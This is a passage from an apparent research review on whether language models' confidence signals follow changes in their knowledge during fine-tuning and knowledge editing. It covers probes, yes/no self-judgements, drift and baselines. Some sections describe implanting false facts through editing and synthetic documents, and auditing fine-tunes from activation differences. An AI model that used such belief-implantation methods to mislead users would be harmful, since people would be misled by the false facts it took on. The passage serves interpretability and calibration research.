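The sign metric only measures which of two confidences is higher. A study that tests whether their sizes are right has to correct for how it chose the questions. Wang and colleagues give the example of two checkpoints that each have an independent 80% chance of answering any question correctly, so the right confidence is always 0.8. But the contrast set contains only questions that exactly one checkpoint answers correctly, so in this example each checkpoint is right on only half of them. A perfectly calibrated signal therefore looks badly overconfident on that set.

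The correction asks how likely checkpoint 1 is to be the right one, given that exactly one is. If p₁ and p₂ are the original confidences and the two outcomes are independent, the chance that only checkpoint 1 is right is p₁(1 − p₂), and the chance that only checkpoint 2 is right is p₂(1 − p₁). Dividing by their sum gives the new confidences:

p₁′ = p₁(1 − p₂) / Z and p₂′ = p₂(1 − p₁) / Z

Z = p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)

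With confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, the two products are 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Their sum is 0.42, so the new confidences are about 0.86 and 0.14. The pair (0.8, 0.8) becomes (0.5, 0.5), as it should. The correction never changes which confidence is higher, so it doesn't affect the sign metric.

Independence is a questionable assumption for checkpoints, because the later one developed from the earlier one and keeps most of its answers. Wang and colleagues reply that the later checkpoint can't have inherited its answers to contrast-set questions, since the two checkpoints answer those differently. As a check, they fitted a correction to the evaluation data instead of assuming independence, and the comparison between methods came out much the same.

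### Copy and surrogate scores

Wang and colleagues compare each signal with two baselines built from an earlier checkpoint. The copy baseline reuses the earlier checkpoint's stated confidence in its own answer for the later checkpoints. It contains no information about the later checkpoints, so its AUROC on a contrast set is exactly 0.5. On the full question sets, though, its AUROC was at least 0.80, because checkpoints mostly know the same things. A signal can therefore predict a later checkpoint's errors well without following any change in what the checkpoint knows.

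In the surrogate baseline, the earlier checkpoint rates the later checkpoints' answers. Suppose one later checkpoint gives Canberra as the capital of Australia and another gives Sydney. The earlier checkpoint might have answered Melbourne but still rate Canberra as more plausible than Sydney. It would then rank the two answers correctly using only what it already knew.

The surrogate beat chance in all of Wang and colleagues' tests on trivia and Jeopardy questions. A signal read from a later checkpoint therefore has to beat the surrogate, not just chance, before we can conclude that it reflects what that checkpoint has since learned.

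### Frozen or retrained probes

A probe applied to two versions of a model can be frozen, meaning it is fit once and then applied unchanged, or retrained on each version. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) compares frozen probes with retrained ones, which it calls "refit", across training checkpoints. The accuracy of the two kinds changed differently over the later stages of training. The probes were used to identify which of several tasks a prompt had assigned to which name, so the experiments tested memory for the prompt rather than stored facts.

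Retraining the probe weakens the main advantage of holding the question fixed. A question-only predictor gives the same question the same score unless it is retrained. If a model has become better at chemistry, a new classifier trained on its latest results can learn from the questions alone that chemistry answers are now usually right. Its scores on chemistry questions will go up, and it will appear to follow knowledge without using anything inside the model. Anyone who retrains the probe should therefore compare it with a question-only classifier retrained on the same results.

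Frozen probes avoid this problem but can miss knowledge that is there. Further training may change how a network encodes a property, and the old probe then reads along the wrong direction. In an extreme case, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that probes matched to a model fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. The information was still present in the nine cases where the team tried a repair. They fitted an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) between the old and new activations for the same inputs, without using labels, and the probes worked again.

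This sort of realignment could be a useful compromise for knowledge experiments, since a map fitted without labels can't learn which subjects the model has become good at. But the map would have to be fitted on text unrelated to the target facts. Otherwise it might translate the new activations for questions about those facts back into the old ones and erase the change the experiment is meant to detect.

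Drift isn't always so severe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes trained on a base model can still work on a distilled successor, which is trained on another model's outputs. The paper studied probes for harmful requests, and probes for correctness may behave differently.

A frozen probe needs to be tested before researchers rely on it. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a way to do this for probes of whether a model treats a claim as true. On held-out data, the probes had an AUROC of 0.947 for Qwen3-14B and 0.966 for Llama 3.3 70B, and the team then measured how far the probes' scores drifted across fine-tuned versions of the models. A correctness probe can be checked on questions whose knowledge state did not change. If it still separates right answers from wrong ones there, but its score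 does not rise on newly learned facts, that counts against knowledge tracking. If the probe has stopped working everywhere, the result is not evidence for or against tracking.

### Signals read before or after the answer

The argument for holding the question fixed also assumes that the signal comes from the question alone. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) uses such a signal. Its probe, KEEN, uses even less text than a question. The model receives the words "This document describes" followed by a name, and fine-tuning does not change this input. KEEN averages the activations at the name's last token over three layers, about three quarters of the way through the network, and uses that average to predict what share of a set of questions about the person or thing the model will answer correctly.

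But KEEN gives only one score per name, so it can't show that the model has learned where someone was born but not when. This makes it hard to distinguish knowledge from familiarity using KEEN alone.

Other signals require an answer. One method that Wang and colleagues test shows the checkpoint a question with the checkpoint's own answer and asks for a confidence from 0 to 9. If the question asks for Australia's capital, and the earlier checkpoint answers Sydney while the later one answers Canberra, the two prompts differ. Anyone who knows the capital would give the second a higher score without access to the model. The surrogate is meant to measure this effect, but it can do so only as far as the earlier checkpoint's knowledge goes, and an outside reader that knows more could do better.

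Researchers could make the input identical again by asking both checkpoints to rate "Canberra", but that would test a different question. A checkpoint that has learned the capital will rate Canberra as more likely, which shows that it knows the fact but not that its confidence tracks whether its own answers are right.

### Fixing the model as well as the question

A different design keeps the question and the model fixed and compares right and wrong attempts. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, did this with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter looped model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin gave it logic puzzles with a few facts and rules, and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Because the model samples its words at random, four attempts at one puzzle can end differently.

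The probe read the model's activations over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only attempts that had not yet stated an answer. Kirin paired right and wrong attempts at the same puzzle. On 73 pairs from 43 puzzles held out from training, the probe scored the right attempt higher 74% of the time (AUROC 0.740, 95% interval 0.636 to 0.831). Puzzle difficulty can't explain this result, because it is the same within each pair. Comparisons between different puzzles are much easier to misread. In those comparisons, the activations alone had an AUROC of 0.683, while a baseline made from token probabilities and simple facts about the puzzle had 0.681.

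The weights, and so the stored knowledge, are also identical within each pair, so a signal read at the end of the question would give both attempts the same score. The design can therefore test only signals that appear after the model starts writing, when the two texts differ. The difference matters because a simple classifier that used only the words of the prompt and the same 48 tokens picked the right attempt in 75% of the pairs, as often as the probe did.

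Both may have been detecting whether an attempt was about to state its answer first. Over all 237 pairs in that set of puzzles, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong attempt was about to do so, and 52% of the time otherwise. Kirin ran this check after seeing the main result. The main result has also not been confirmed elsewhere. The probe favoured the right attempt in 53% of pairs on school mathematics problems and in 57% on a closely related model, and both intervals include 50%.

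## Does the signal rise when facts are added by fine-tuning?

Direct tests have given different results. When Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned a model on text about a person or thing, the score from their KEEN probe rose about as much as the model's accuracy did. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught models the answers to factual questions, and most of the models became worse at judging which questions they could answer. But these studies used different signals, kinds of training text and measures of success, so their results may conflict less than they seem to.

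### A probe score that rose with accuracy

Gottesman and Geva ran their test in 2024 on LLaMA2 7B, a 2023 model. Before any fine-tuning, the KEEN probe's predictions from a name alone correlated at 0.64 with the model's accuracy on names outside the probe's training set. Views of the corresponding Wikipedia page, a rough measure of fame, correlated at 0.27. KEEN therefore captures a good deal that page views miss, though page views may be a poor guide to how often a name appears in training data.

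The team chose 20 subjects and collected paragraphs from their Wikipedia pages. For each subject, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on the paragraphs about it for 100 passes, using LoRA to train less than 0.5% of the parameters. They then applied the original probe, without retraining it, to each fine-tuned copy. On average, accuracy on questions about the subject rose by 0.16 and the KEEN score by 0.18.

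They also scored 256 subjects whose pages the model had not been fine-tuned on. These scores stayed roughly constant, so a general upward drift in the probe's output can't explain the rise.

Familiarity with the name can still explain the rise in the signal, because the model was trained on the paragraphs about each subject 100 times. Gottesman and Geva did not include a control in which the training text repeated the name without giving the facts.

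### Answers that disappeared while the score stayed up

Accuracy on the other subjects fell after fine-tuning, but their KEEN scores didn't. Gottesman and Geva suspected that the model still held the information but could no longer use it to answer. To test this, they took the copy trained on the page about Adil Shamoo and picked 85 other subjects for which accuracy had dropped while the score had held steady or risen. Average accuracy on these had fallen from 0.50 to 0.24, while the average score had risen from 0.46 to 0.49. Because they picked these subjects for the mismatch, we can't use them to estimate how common it is.

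The test used activation patching, which copies activations from one point in a network's computation into another. The team gave the fine-tuned model a question and took the activations for the subject's name from one of layers 20 to 23. They inserted these into layer 30, the second-to-last layer, so that the information about the name skipped the layers in between. Accuracy rose by 0.24 on average, almost back to its original level. In another version, they inserted the fine-tuned model's activations for the whole question into layer 30 of the original model, and accuracy rose by 0.27.

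For example, the original model correctly answered 71% of the questions about a subject called The Deep, and the fine-tuned model answered none correctly. Both kinds of patching brought accuracy back to 71%. The KEEN score had barely changed, from 0.51 to 0.52.

Gottesman and Geva conclude that the later layers of the fine-tuned model suppress information that is still present, and that KEEN reflects what the model encodes. If so, KEEN does not follow the knowledge state in the sense used here, because its score did not fall even though the model could no longer produce the answers.

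The patching also doesn't establish that KEEN detects the encoded facts. Fine-tuning on a page about Adil Shamoo shouldn't make The Deep less familiar to the model, so a familiarity detector's score would have stayed level too.

The reported recovery is probably too large as well. The team counted a question as correct if patching from any of the four layers produced the right answer, which gave the model four attempts. For a subject called Recovery, the original model answered 17% of the questions correctly without patching. Patching raised this to 50% in the fine-tuned model and 67% in the original model. A fairer baseline would give the original model the same four attempts with its own activations.

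### A yes/no judgement that got worse

"Feeling of knowing" is a psychologist's term for a person's sense that they could recall something. Fu and colleagues use it for a model's judgement of whether it can answer a question, without implying that the model has any experience. They show the model a question, ask "Can you answer this question correctly?" and compute

J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

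The prompt doesn't contain an answer, so it stays the same before and after training. A J above 0.5 counts as a "yes". Fu and colleagues define the illusion rate as the share of wrongly answered questions that receive a "yes", and the omission rate as the share of correctly answered questions that receive a "no".

In a preliminary comparison, they trained seven models on factual questions and answers. The table gives each figure before and after that training. The last column is the share of all questions that the model judged it could answer, which follows from the accuracy and the two error rates.

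| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC of J | Illusion (%) | Omission (%) | "Yes" overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20 → 22 | 0.519 → 0.503 | 28 → 1 | 85 → 98 | 25 → 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35 → 41 | 0.529 → 0.494 | 56 → 62 | 38 → 36 | 58 → 63 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39 → 51 | 0.739 → 0.519 | 8 → 18 | 68 → 86 | 17 → 16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53 → 60 | 0.724 → 0.682 | 51 → 36 | 20 → 39 | 66 → 51 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66 → 72 | 0.762 → 0.766 | 50 → 59 | 19 → 15 | 70 → 78 |
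| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 → 72 | 0.819 → 0.793 | 62 → 73 | 8 → 8 | 82 → 87 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 74 → 76 | 0.672 → 0.634 | 81 → 70 | 16 → 25 | 83 → 74 |

Accuracy rose in every model, and AUROC fell in six of the seven, but the errors changed in different directions. Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B became better at answering but classified far fewer questions as answerable. The smallest Qwen model almost stopped answering "yes".

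Qwen2.5-14B's judgements come closest to tracking its knowledge. It gave more correct answers and judged "yes" more often, and its AUROC held steady. But its illusion rate rose by nine points while its omission rate fell by only four, so the share of "yes" judgements grew more on questions it got wrong than on those it got right.

### Different results for the same model

For Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC fell much more in Fu and colleagues' main experiment than in their preliminary one, where it fell by only 0.042. In the main experiment, they trained the model for five passes on 5,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and kept another 1,000 for testing. On the training questions, accuracy rose from 0.680 to 0.874 while AUROC fell from 0.702 to 0.458, slightly worse than chance.

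The paper contains two further measurements of the same model.

| Experiment with Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy | AUROC of J |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary comparison | 0.53 → 0.60 | 0.724 → 0.682 |
| Separate comparison, scored by exact match | 0.472 → 0.558 | 0.735 → 0.592 |
| Main experiment, training questions | 0.680 → 0.874 | 0.702 → 0.458 |
| Main experiment, held-out questions | 0.672 → 0.546 | 0.688 → 0.519 |
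| Repeat with three random seeds, held-out questions | 0.672 → 0.521 | 0.688 → 0.627 |

Some of the variation probably comes from how heavily the model was trained in each experiment. Accuracy on the training questions rose by 19 points in the main experiment and 7 in the preliminary comparison, which suggests the main experiment used heavier training. That can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy rose by only 9 points in the exact-match comparison and AUROC still fell by 0.143. The paper gives few details of the preliminary training, so it is hard to say more.

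The repeat runs used the same learning rate and number of passes as the main experiment but processed eight examples at a time on each device instead of one, which normally means fewer, less noisy updates. AUROC on the held-out questions was 0.627, compared with 0.519 in the main experiment. The three seeds differed by less than 0.02, so random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the gap. AUROC falls for this model in every experiment, but it seems to fall to near chance only with one particular training setup.

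The damage from the main training run extended beyond the words "yes" and "no", because other signals also did badly afterwards. On the training questions, the AUROC of the probability that the model gave to its own answer fell from 0.723 before training to 0.590 after it. On both sets of questions, measures of agreement among repeated answers scored between 0.53 and 0.57 after training.

### What AUROC can hide

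A falling AUROC does not mean that the judgement failed to rise on the newly learned questions. AUROC compares right and wrong answers within one version of the model, and training changes which questions belong in each group. In this invented example, a model learns 30 facts:

| Questions | Number | Signal before | Signal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 50 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Newly learned | 30 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
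| Wrong before and after | 20 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The signal has risen only on the learned questions, as it should if it follows knowledge. Before training, every correctly answered question outranks every wrongly answered one, so AUROC is 1. After training, the 30 learned questions count as correct, but their signal hasn't risen far enough and they still rank below the 20 wrong ones. AUROC therefore falls to 50/80, or 0.625.

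AUROC can also rise when the signal hasn't changed. If training mostly teaches the model to answer questions that already had a high J, those questions move from the incorrect group to the correct one, so J ranks correct answers above incorrect ones more often.

The direct test would compare J before and after training, both on the questions whose answers went from wrong to right and on those whose answers stayed wrong. Fu and colleagues don't report this, but their error rates allow a rougher test. Before the main training run, Qwen2.5-7B classified about 81% of questions as answerable in both the training and held-out sets. Afterwards, it classified almost all of them as answerable, a rise of nearly 19 points in each set.

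The share of "yes" judgements rose by about the same amount on the training questions, where accuracy rose by 19 points, and on the held-out questions, where accuracy fell by 13 points. The difference-in-differences is therefore close to zero, as a general rise in confidence would produce. Without the held-out questions, the result would have looked like excellent tracking. The calculation is crude because it counts only whether J passed 0.5. J may have risen further on the training questions without changing the count, and a share that starts at 81% has little room to rise.

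KEEN passed the control that the yes/no judgement in this run appears to fail, since its scores for other subjects stayed level after fine-tuning.

### Editing facts directly

Knowledge editing inserts a fact into a model without ordinary fine-tuning. Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, tested three methods on ten models. ROME finds a layer that contributes strongly to a fact and rewrites weights there. MEND uses small helper networks to calculate the weight changes. IKE puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Some of the inserted facts were false, such as that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria.

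Their signal was the probability of the answer's tokens. They report the average probability minus accuracy, so adding accuracy back gives the average. For Llama3.2-3B, ROME raised accuracy on reworded prompts from 0.125 to 0.673 and the average probability from 0.094 to 0.516. The average probability therefore rose by 0.42, while accuracy rose by 0.55. When the prompt used the exact wording of the edit, the two rose almost equally, to 0.923 and 0.975.

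On reworded prompts, the rise in confidence after ROME edits on this dataset was between 67% and 97% of the rise in accuracy across the five models without chat training. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds once the new answer is more probable than the alternatives, so nothing pushes its probability up to match the model's accuracy. They also found that chat-trained versions were mostly more confident than the base versions, which partly offset the shortfall in confidence.

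So this signal rose a lot, but not all the way. Its rise is weak evidence of self-monitoring, because the signal is the probability of the new answer, which is close to what editing changes. For the same question, the team also measured the probability of the old answer ("United States of America") in the original model but of the new answer ("Syria") in the edited model.

Fu and colleagues edited 200 facts with MEMIT, a related method that edits many facts at once. Accuracy on those facts rose from 0.035 to 0.640, while the AUROC of J fell from 0.594 to 0.553. Only seven of the 200 answers were right before the edit, so the starting AUROC is very uncertain. On held-out trivia questions, accuracy and AUROC both fell slightly.

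Editing can also disturb a model's confidence about unedited facts. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, measured how strongly Qwen2.5-7B favoured its remembered answer over a different one in a document. After 1,000 LoRA edits, the model's score on a broad exam benchmark had not changed, but its strong preferences had become a much poorer guide to which answer was right. Random weight changes of similar size had almost no such effect. This study concerns trust in documents, so it doesn't test whether a signal rises with new knowledge.

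### Training the judgement across knowledge states

If fact training leaves the judgement out of date, training the judgement as well can help, but it doesn't always. In the preliminary comparison, Fu and colleagues followed fact training with training on whether the model's answers were correct. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised AUROC to 0.100 above its original value and kept the seven-point gain in accuracy. In a separate experiment, LLaMA-2 7B and 13B stayed at an AUROC of 0.500 whether the team trained them on facts, judgements or both.

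Judgement training on a single version of a model may only teach it to recognise hard questions. The main method is meant to prevent this by giving the same question different labels as the model's knowledge changes.

The first experiment uses a gentler way of teaching facts. The model writes 32 responses to each question, and the team replaces any wrong answer with the correct one, leaving the rest of the response unchanged. If the model attributes *Pride and Prejudice* to Charlotte Brontë, for example, the corrected response names Jane Austen instead. The training loss covers only the answer's words. Accuracy on the training questions rose from 0.680 to 0.966, while accuracy on held-out questions stayed about level at 0.679.

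The judgement still got worse. AUROC fell from 0.702 to 0.575 on the training questions and from 0.688 to 0.603 on the held-out ones. The loss of older knowledge in the standard run therefore can't be the only reason the judgement got worse.

Fu and colleagues saved the model at several points during this training. They then froze the saved versions and trained one additional LoRA adapter, φ, to judge all of them. For question q and saved version t, let y_t(q) be 1 if that version answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The training loss is

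L(φ) = average over q and t of −log P(y_t(q) | q, version t, φ)

Suppose an early training checkpoint gets a question wrong and the final model gets it right. The adapter should then output "no" with the early checkpoint and "yes" with the final model. A predictor that uses only the question can't fit both labels.

The last stage uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs. The model writes brief reasoning, judges whether it can answer ("yes" or "no"), then gives either an answer or an explanation of why it can't. The penalty for a wrong answer after "yes" is larger than the reward for a valid explanation after "no".

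| Stage | Accuracy, training / held-out | AUROC, training / held-out | Illusion, training / held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.680 / 0.672 | 0.702 / 0.688 | 0.653 / 0.683 |
| After gentler fact training | 0.966 / 0.679 | 0.575 / 0.603 | 0.589 / 0.601 |
| After judgement training | 0.967 / 0.699 | 0.803 / 0.770 | 0.350 / 0.478 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.961 / 0.692 | 0.817 / 0.809 | 0.250 / 0.432 |

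The improvement from judgement training held up across four training runs, with an average held-out AUROC of 0.777. The full method improved the judgement less on another dataset, Natural Questions, where AUROC was 0.629 for the original model, 0.585 after standard fact training and 0.647 after the full method.

These results show that judgement training repairs the ranking, but they don't establish that the repaired judgement follows individual facts. Held-out accuracy barely changed, so a good estimate of each question's difficulty could do well on that set. EliCal, an existing confidence-training method, reached an AUROC of 0.810 on the held-out questions with the original model, without any new facts. Estimating difficulty may also help on the training questions, because the model ends up answering 97% of them correctly and the few it still gets wrong are likely to be unusually hard or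 to have faulty answer keys.

A smaller experiment applied one trained adapter to successive saved versions. AUROC stayed above 0.80 for every version while accuracy changed substantially. But AUROC still ranks questions separately within each version, so a fixed difficulty score could do fairly well if the model learned the easier questions first. Illusions on held-out questions also became more common in later versions, which suggests that part of the change in the judgement was a general shift towards "yes". A paired comparison, such as the sign metric of Wang and colleagues, would separate these possibilities, but Fu and colleagues don't report one.

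Their test with repeated updates gives evidence of how long a repair lasts. They split the 5,000 questions into three parts and taught the model one part after another. Over the three rounds, an adapter trained after the first round and then frozen had a held-out AUROC of 0.798, 0.776 and 0.754, and its illusion rate rose from 0.455 to 0.752. When they retrained the adapter each round, AUROC stayed close to 0.80 and the illusion rate fell to 0.195. After two further updates, the frozen adapter could still rank questions reasonably well, but its "yes" answers were much less trustworthy.

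### What the trained judgement responds to

Fu and colleagues also tested the trained judgement, J, on 1,149 questions selected from a pool of 5,000 because the model answered them wrongly in all 16 attempts. J averaged 0.413 when the wrong answers varied widely and 0.808 when the model nearly always gave the same one. Knowledge of the right answer can't explain this difference, because the model never produced it. The overall rank correlation between J and consistency was a modest 0.24, and only 31 questions were in the most consistent group.

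They then placed short pieces of text before 1,460 questions, after removing any text that contained the answer. The results fit the same pattern:

| Text before the question | Average J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 0.408 |
| Unrelated words | 0.184 | 0.424 |
| Related words | 0.674 | 0.478 |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.298 | 0.436 |
| Correct related sentences | 0.677 | 0.510 |
| Incorrect related sentences | 0.772 | 0.397 |

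Unrelated words made J collapse even though accuracy rose slightly. Incorrect sentences on the right subject gave the highest J and the lowest accuracy. This resembles the psychologist Asher Koriat's 1993 theory that people infer a feeling of knowing from whatever comes to mind, without checking memory directly. Fu and colleagues don't claim that their model works the same way. They also didn't run these tests on the model before judgement training, so the sensitivity may have come from that training or existed before it.

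Teaching a model a fact also makes related material easier to retrieve, which seriously complicates tests that add facts. A signal that responds to related material should rise whether or not the model learned the particular answer.

The signal also depends on what the model has already written. On 440 mathematics problems, J had an AUROC of 0.60 when the model saw only the problem and 0.91 when it also saw its full reasoning. The second figure draws on the attempted solution, so it is weak evidence about whether the model could tell from the question alone.

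### Internal probes and stated judgements

KEEN and the yes/no results would be consistent if training left an internal signal of knowledge intact but disrupted the steps that turn it into a statement. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) argues for this view. In its experiments, fine-tuning made models less willing to admit ignorance, but probes on the fine-tuned models could still separate known questions from unknown ones. However, these probes were trained on the fine-tuned models, so they may only detect question difficulty. KEEN is better evidence here because its probe was frozen.

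Fu and colleagues used causal tracing to find where in the network the judgement arises. They corrupted the model's representation of the subject's name, which disrupted its yes/no judgement, and then restored the correct activations one layer at a time to see which layers brought the judgement back. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect was strongest about two-thirds of the way through the network, and across six wordings of the yes/no prompt it peaked at layer 20 or 21 of 28. Earlier work using the same method had placed factual recall nearer one-third of the way through. Fu and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign that the judgement is a separate step that acts on what the model has recalled.

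The evidence for a separate step is suggestive at best. The figure for recall comes from work on older models. Also, the late effect appeared mainly at the final tokens of the prompt, where a network prepares its output, while restoring activations at the question's own tokens had its effect in the early and middle layers. The late effect could therefore come from producing any reply, not from judging knowledge in particular. Fu and colleagues caution that the location depends on the prompt and the intervention.

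Their measurements of weight changes suggest how a separate judgement could become unreliable after new facts are added. Training on facts changed the early and middle layers most, while training on judgements mainly changed the late ones. After fact training, a nearly unchanged judging mechanism may work less well because the activations it receives have changed, much as a frozen probe can fail when a network changes how it encodes a property. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

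Depth alone can't explain why KEEN did better, because KEEN reads the network at about three-quarters of its depth, slightly after the yes/no effect peaks. Position in the text may matter more. KEEN reads the name itself, whereas J depends on everything the model does afterwards to choose between two words. Gottesman and Geva's patching also suggests this, since information about the name was still present at a stage after which the model failed to use it.

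The two studies also used very different training text. Each KEEN model was trained on prose about one subject, while Fu and colleagues trained their models to answer thousands of questions. Training on question answering could push a model towards "yes" regardless of which facts it has learned, in a way that training on a few Wikipedia paragraphs might not. The difference between the results could therefore come from the training text rather than the type of signal. Testing this would require applying a frozen internal probe and a yes/no judgement to the same fine-tuned model, which neither study did.

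## What does fine-tuning change besides knowledge?

Fine-tuning a model on new facts also exposes it to repeated names, gives it practice at answering, and shifts its activations in ways unrelated to any particular fact. Some of these side effects can make a signal rise when it isn't following knowledge, and others can hide that it is. A well-chosen comparison can usually show whether the signal follows knowledge. But one of the most natural comparisons, a second copy of the model trained on facts it already knows, has its own side effect.

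### Familiar names without facts

A signal could easily track whether a name is familiar instead of whether the model has learned the fact, because a model can recognise a name and have learned very little about the person. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) examined several sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish language models. Two simple statistics of activation spread distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98 at every size. Across these sizes, the number of familiar athletes about whom the models were reliable rose from 0 to 19 out of 42, but no statistic of this kind tracked this rise. The paper compared models of different sizes, so it doesn't measure the effect of repeating a name during fine-tuning.

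Models also claim to recognise people who don't exist. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14–20% of invented control names as specific people. If a study tests only the names in its training documents, this background rate could be mistaken for an effect of training, so the study also needs a baseline of similar invented names that never appear in those documents.

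Training on confident documents about invented things could also lead a model to treat them as real. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* checks for this by asking whether something is real, starting the model's answer with "It is", and computing

p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

from the probabilities of the next word. Each fictional item has a real partner of the same type, such as another river or another mineral. The average p for the real items stayed between 0.946 and 0.963 in every model, so the training did not upset the test in general. A study of knowledge signals could use the same test to check that the people whose facts it taught and the people it merely named seem equally real to the model.

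### A habit of answering

Training questions nearly always come with an answer, so a model might learn from them to answer any question. That could be why the yes/no judgement in Fu and colleagues' main run moved towards "yes" even on held-out questions.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found some evidence for such a habit in PaLM 2-S, a Google model of the time. They trained it on 12 types of question and tested it on seven others. The more unknown facts the model learned, the less accurate it became, even on the seven types it had not trained on. They fitted a straight line to the results for those types:

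accuracy (%) = 36.2 + 3.2 × known − 3.0 × unknown

Here "known" and "unknown" are the numbers of learned examples of each sort, divided by the size of the training set. For new types of question, the formula predicts 39% accuracy after the model learns a set of only known facts and 33% after it learns a set of only unknown ones. For the 12 trained types, the corresponding predictions are 44% and 29%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns to produce answers with no basis in what it already knows, since learning where one place is can hardly affect its knowledge of who founded another. But the effect on new types of question was less than half as large, so a general habit of producing such answers is probably not the whole explanation.

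Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, give stronger evidence that habit is not the main cause of the lost accuracy. They taught a model which country each of many invented places is in. In one version, the places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. In the other, they had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both versions gave the model the same practice at answering questions about unknown places. After a million invented facts, accuracy on real places outside the training set had fallen by 39 percentage points with the name-like version and by at most 4 with the identifiers.

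Neither study asked the models whether they could answer a question. A model could keep all its old facts and still answer "yes" every time it was asked this, so the habit may still explain changes in stated confidence, even though it doesn't explain forgetting well.

The answers in the training set can change how readily a model replies. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the training answers the model didn't already know with "I don't know", the model answered only 59% of test questions, but 62% of those answers were right, compared with 43% for a model that answered everything. Researchers can control for the habit of answering, without training refusals, by training a second copy on facts the model already knows, with the same question format and number of steps. Because that copy gets the same practice at answering but no new facts, a rise in "yes" answers that both copies share can't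 come from new knowledge.

### Drifting activations

The activations for a question can change even when training leaves its answer alone. Kaplan and colleagues measured this for real places that the model knew well and had not trained on:

drift = average of (1 − cos(h_before, h_after))

Here h is the activation vector at the last token of the place's name, in a middle layer, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Drift reached about 0.05 within the first pass through the training data, whatever kind of names the new places had. Kaplan and colleagues attribute this initial drift to learning the format of the task. Drift stopped at that level when the names were random identifiers, but continued to about 0.11 when they resembled real names. For a single vector, these values would correspond to turns of about 18 and 27 degrees.

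It is unclear how much this drift matters for a frozen probe, because Kaplan and colleagues didn't test one, and a linear probe uses only one direction, which the drift may barely affect. If the drift does affect that direction, it can raise or lower the probe's scores, so it could either look like tracking or hide it. The copy trained on known facts gives an estimate of the drift due to format.

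Experimenters can also reduce the drift. Kaplan and colleagues used a method called self-distillation, which first trains the model on known facts for one pass and saves a copy as the "teacher". Training then continues on known and new facts together, with a penalty whenever the model's next-token probabilities move away from the teacher's:

L = L_task + λ L_distill

With this penalty, drift stayed near 0.05. Accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points from its peak instead of 15, and the model learned almost as many new facts as without it. The method may not suit every study of confidence, because keeping output probabilities close to their old values might also suppress a signal that should rise.

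Random identifiers would also avoid the extra drift, but a probe trained on questions about real people and places may not give meaningful scores for an identifier like "Loc_fcfb46ee".

### A constant shift from narrow training

Training on a single topic can add nearly the same vector to a model's activations on all text, including text about something else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared original and fine-tuned models on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary text samples. At each position they computed

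δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original)

They then translated δ into words. For a model trained on false claims about baking cakes, the top words included "Culinary", even though the sample text was unrelated to cooking.

The study covered 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had been trained on synthetic documents containing false facts. An AI agent was given information derived from δ and asked to work out what each model had been trained on. After at most five exchanges with the models, it identified at least the broad subject for 91% of them. An agent without this information did so for 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

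Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict the next word slightly better by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's. All three models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning text, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. The third, Gemma 3 1B, became slightly worse on ordinary text, but it also did so when they made the same replacement along comparison directions.

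The effect on a linear probe with direction w is simple to work out:

w · (h + δ) = w · h + w · δ

The shift adds the same number, w · δ, to every score, so it can't change the AUROC within one version of the model. But it can raise the average score after training even if the model's knowledge hasn't changed. Subtracting the average change in score on control questions removes this effect.

This works only to the extent that the shift is constant. Minder and colleagues found that its strength varied with position in the text and was generally weaker later on. Target and control questions should therefore have the same wording, with the name in the same place. The calculation also doesn't cover signals such as a yes/no judgement, which later layers compute from the shifted activations.

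Mixing ordinary text into the training data greatly weakens the shift. When there was as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text, the proportion Slocum and colleagues used to implant facts, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the broad subject. However, mixing can also make the model learn the facts less well, as happened with Llama 3.2 1B when adding one ordinary text for every ten documents reduced the trace to the level of the comparison models. Researchers who mix in ordinary text should therefore check again that the model has learned the facts.

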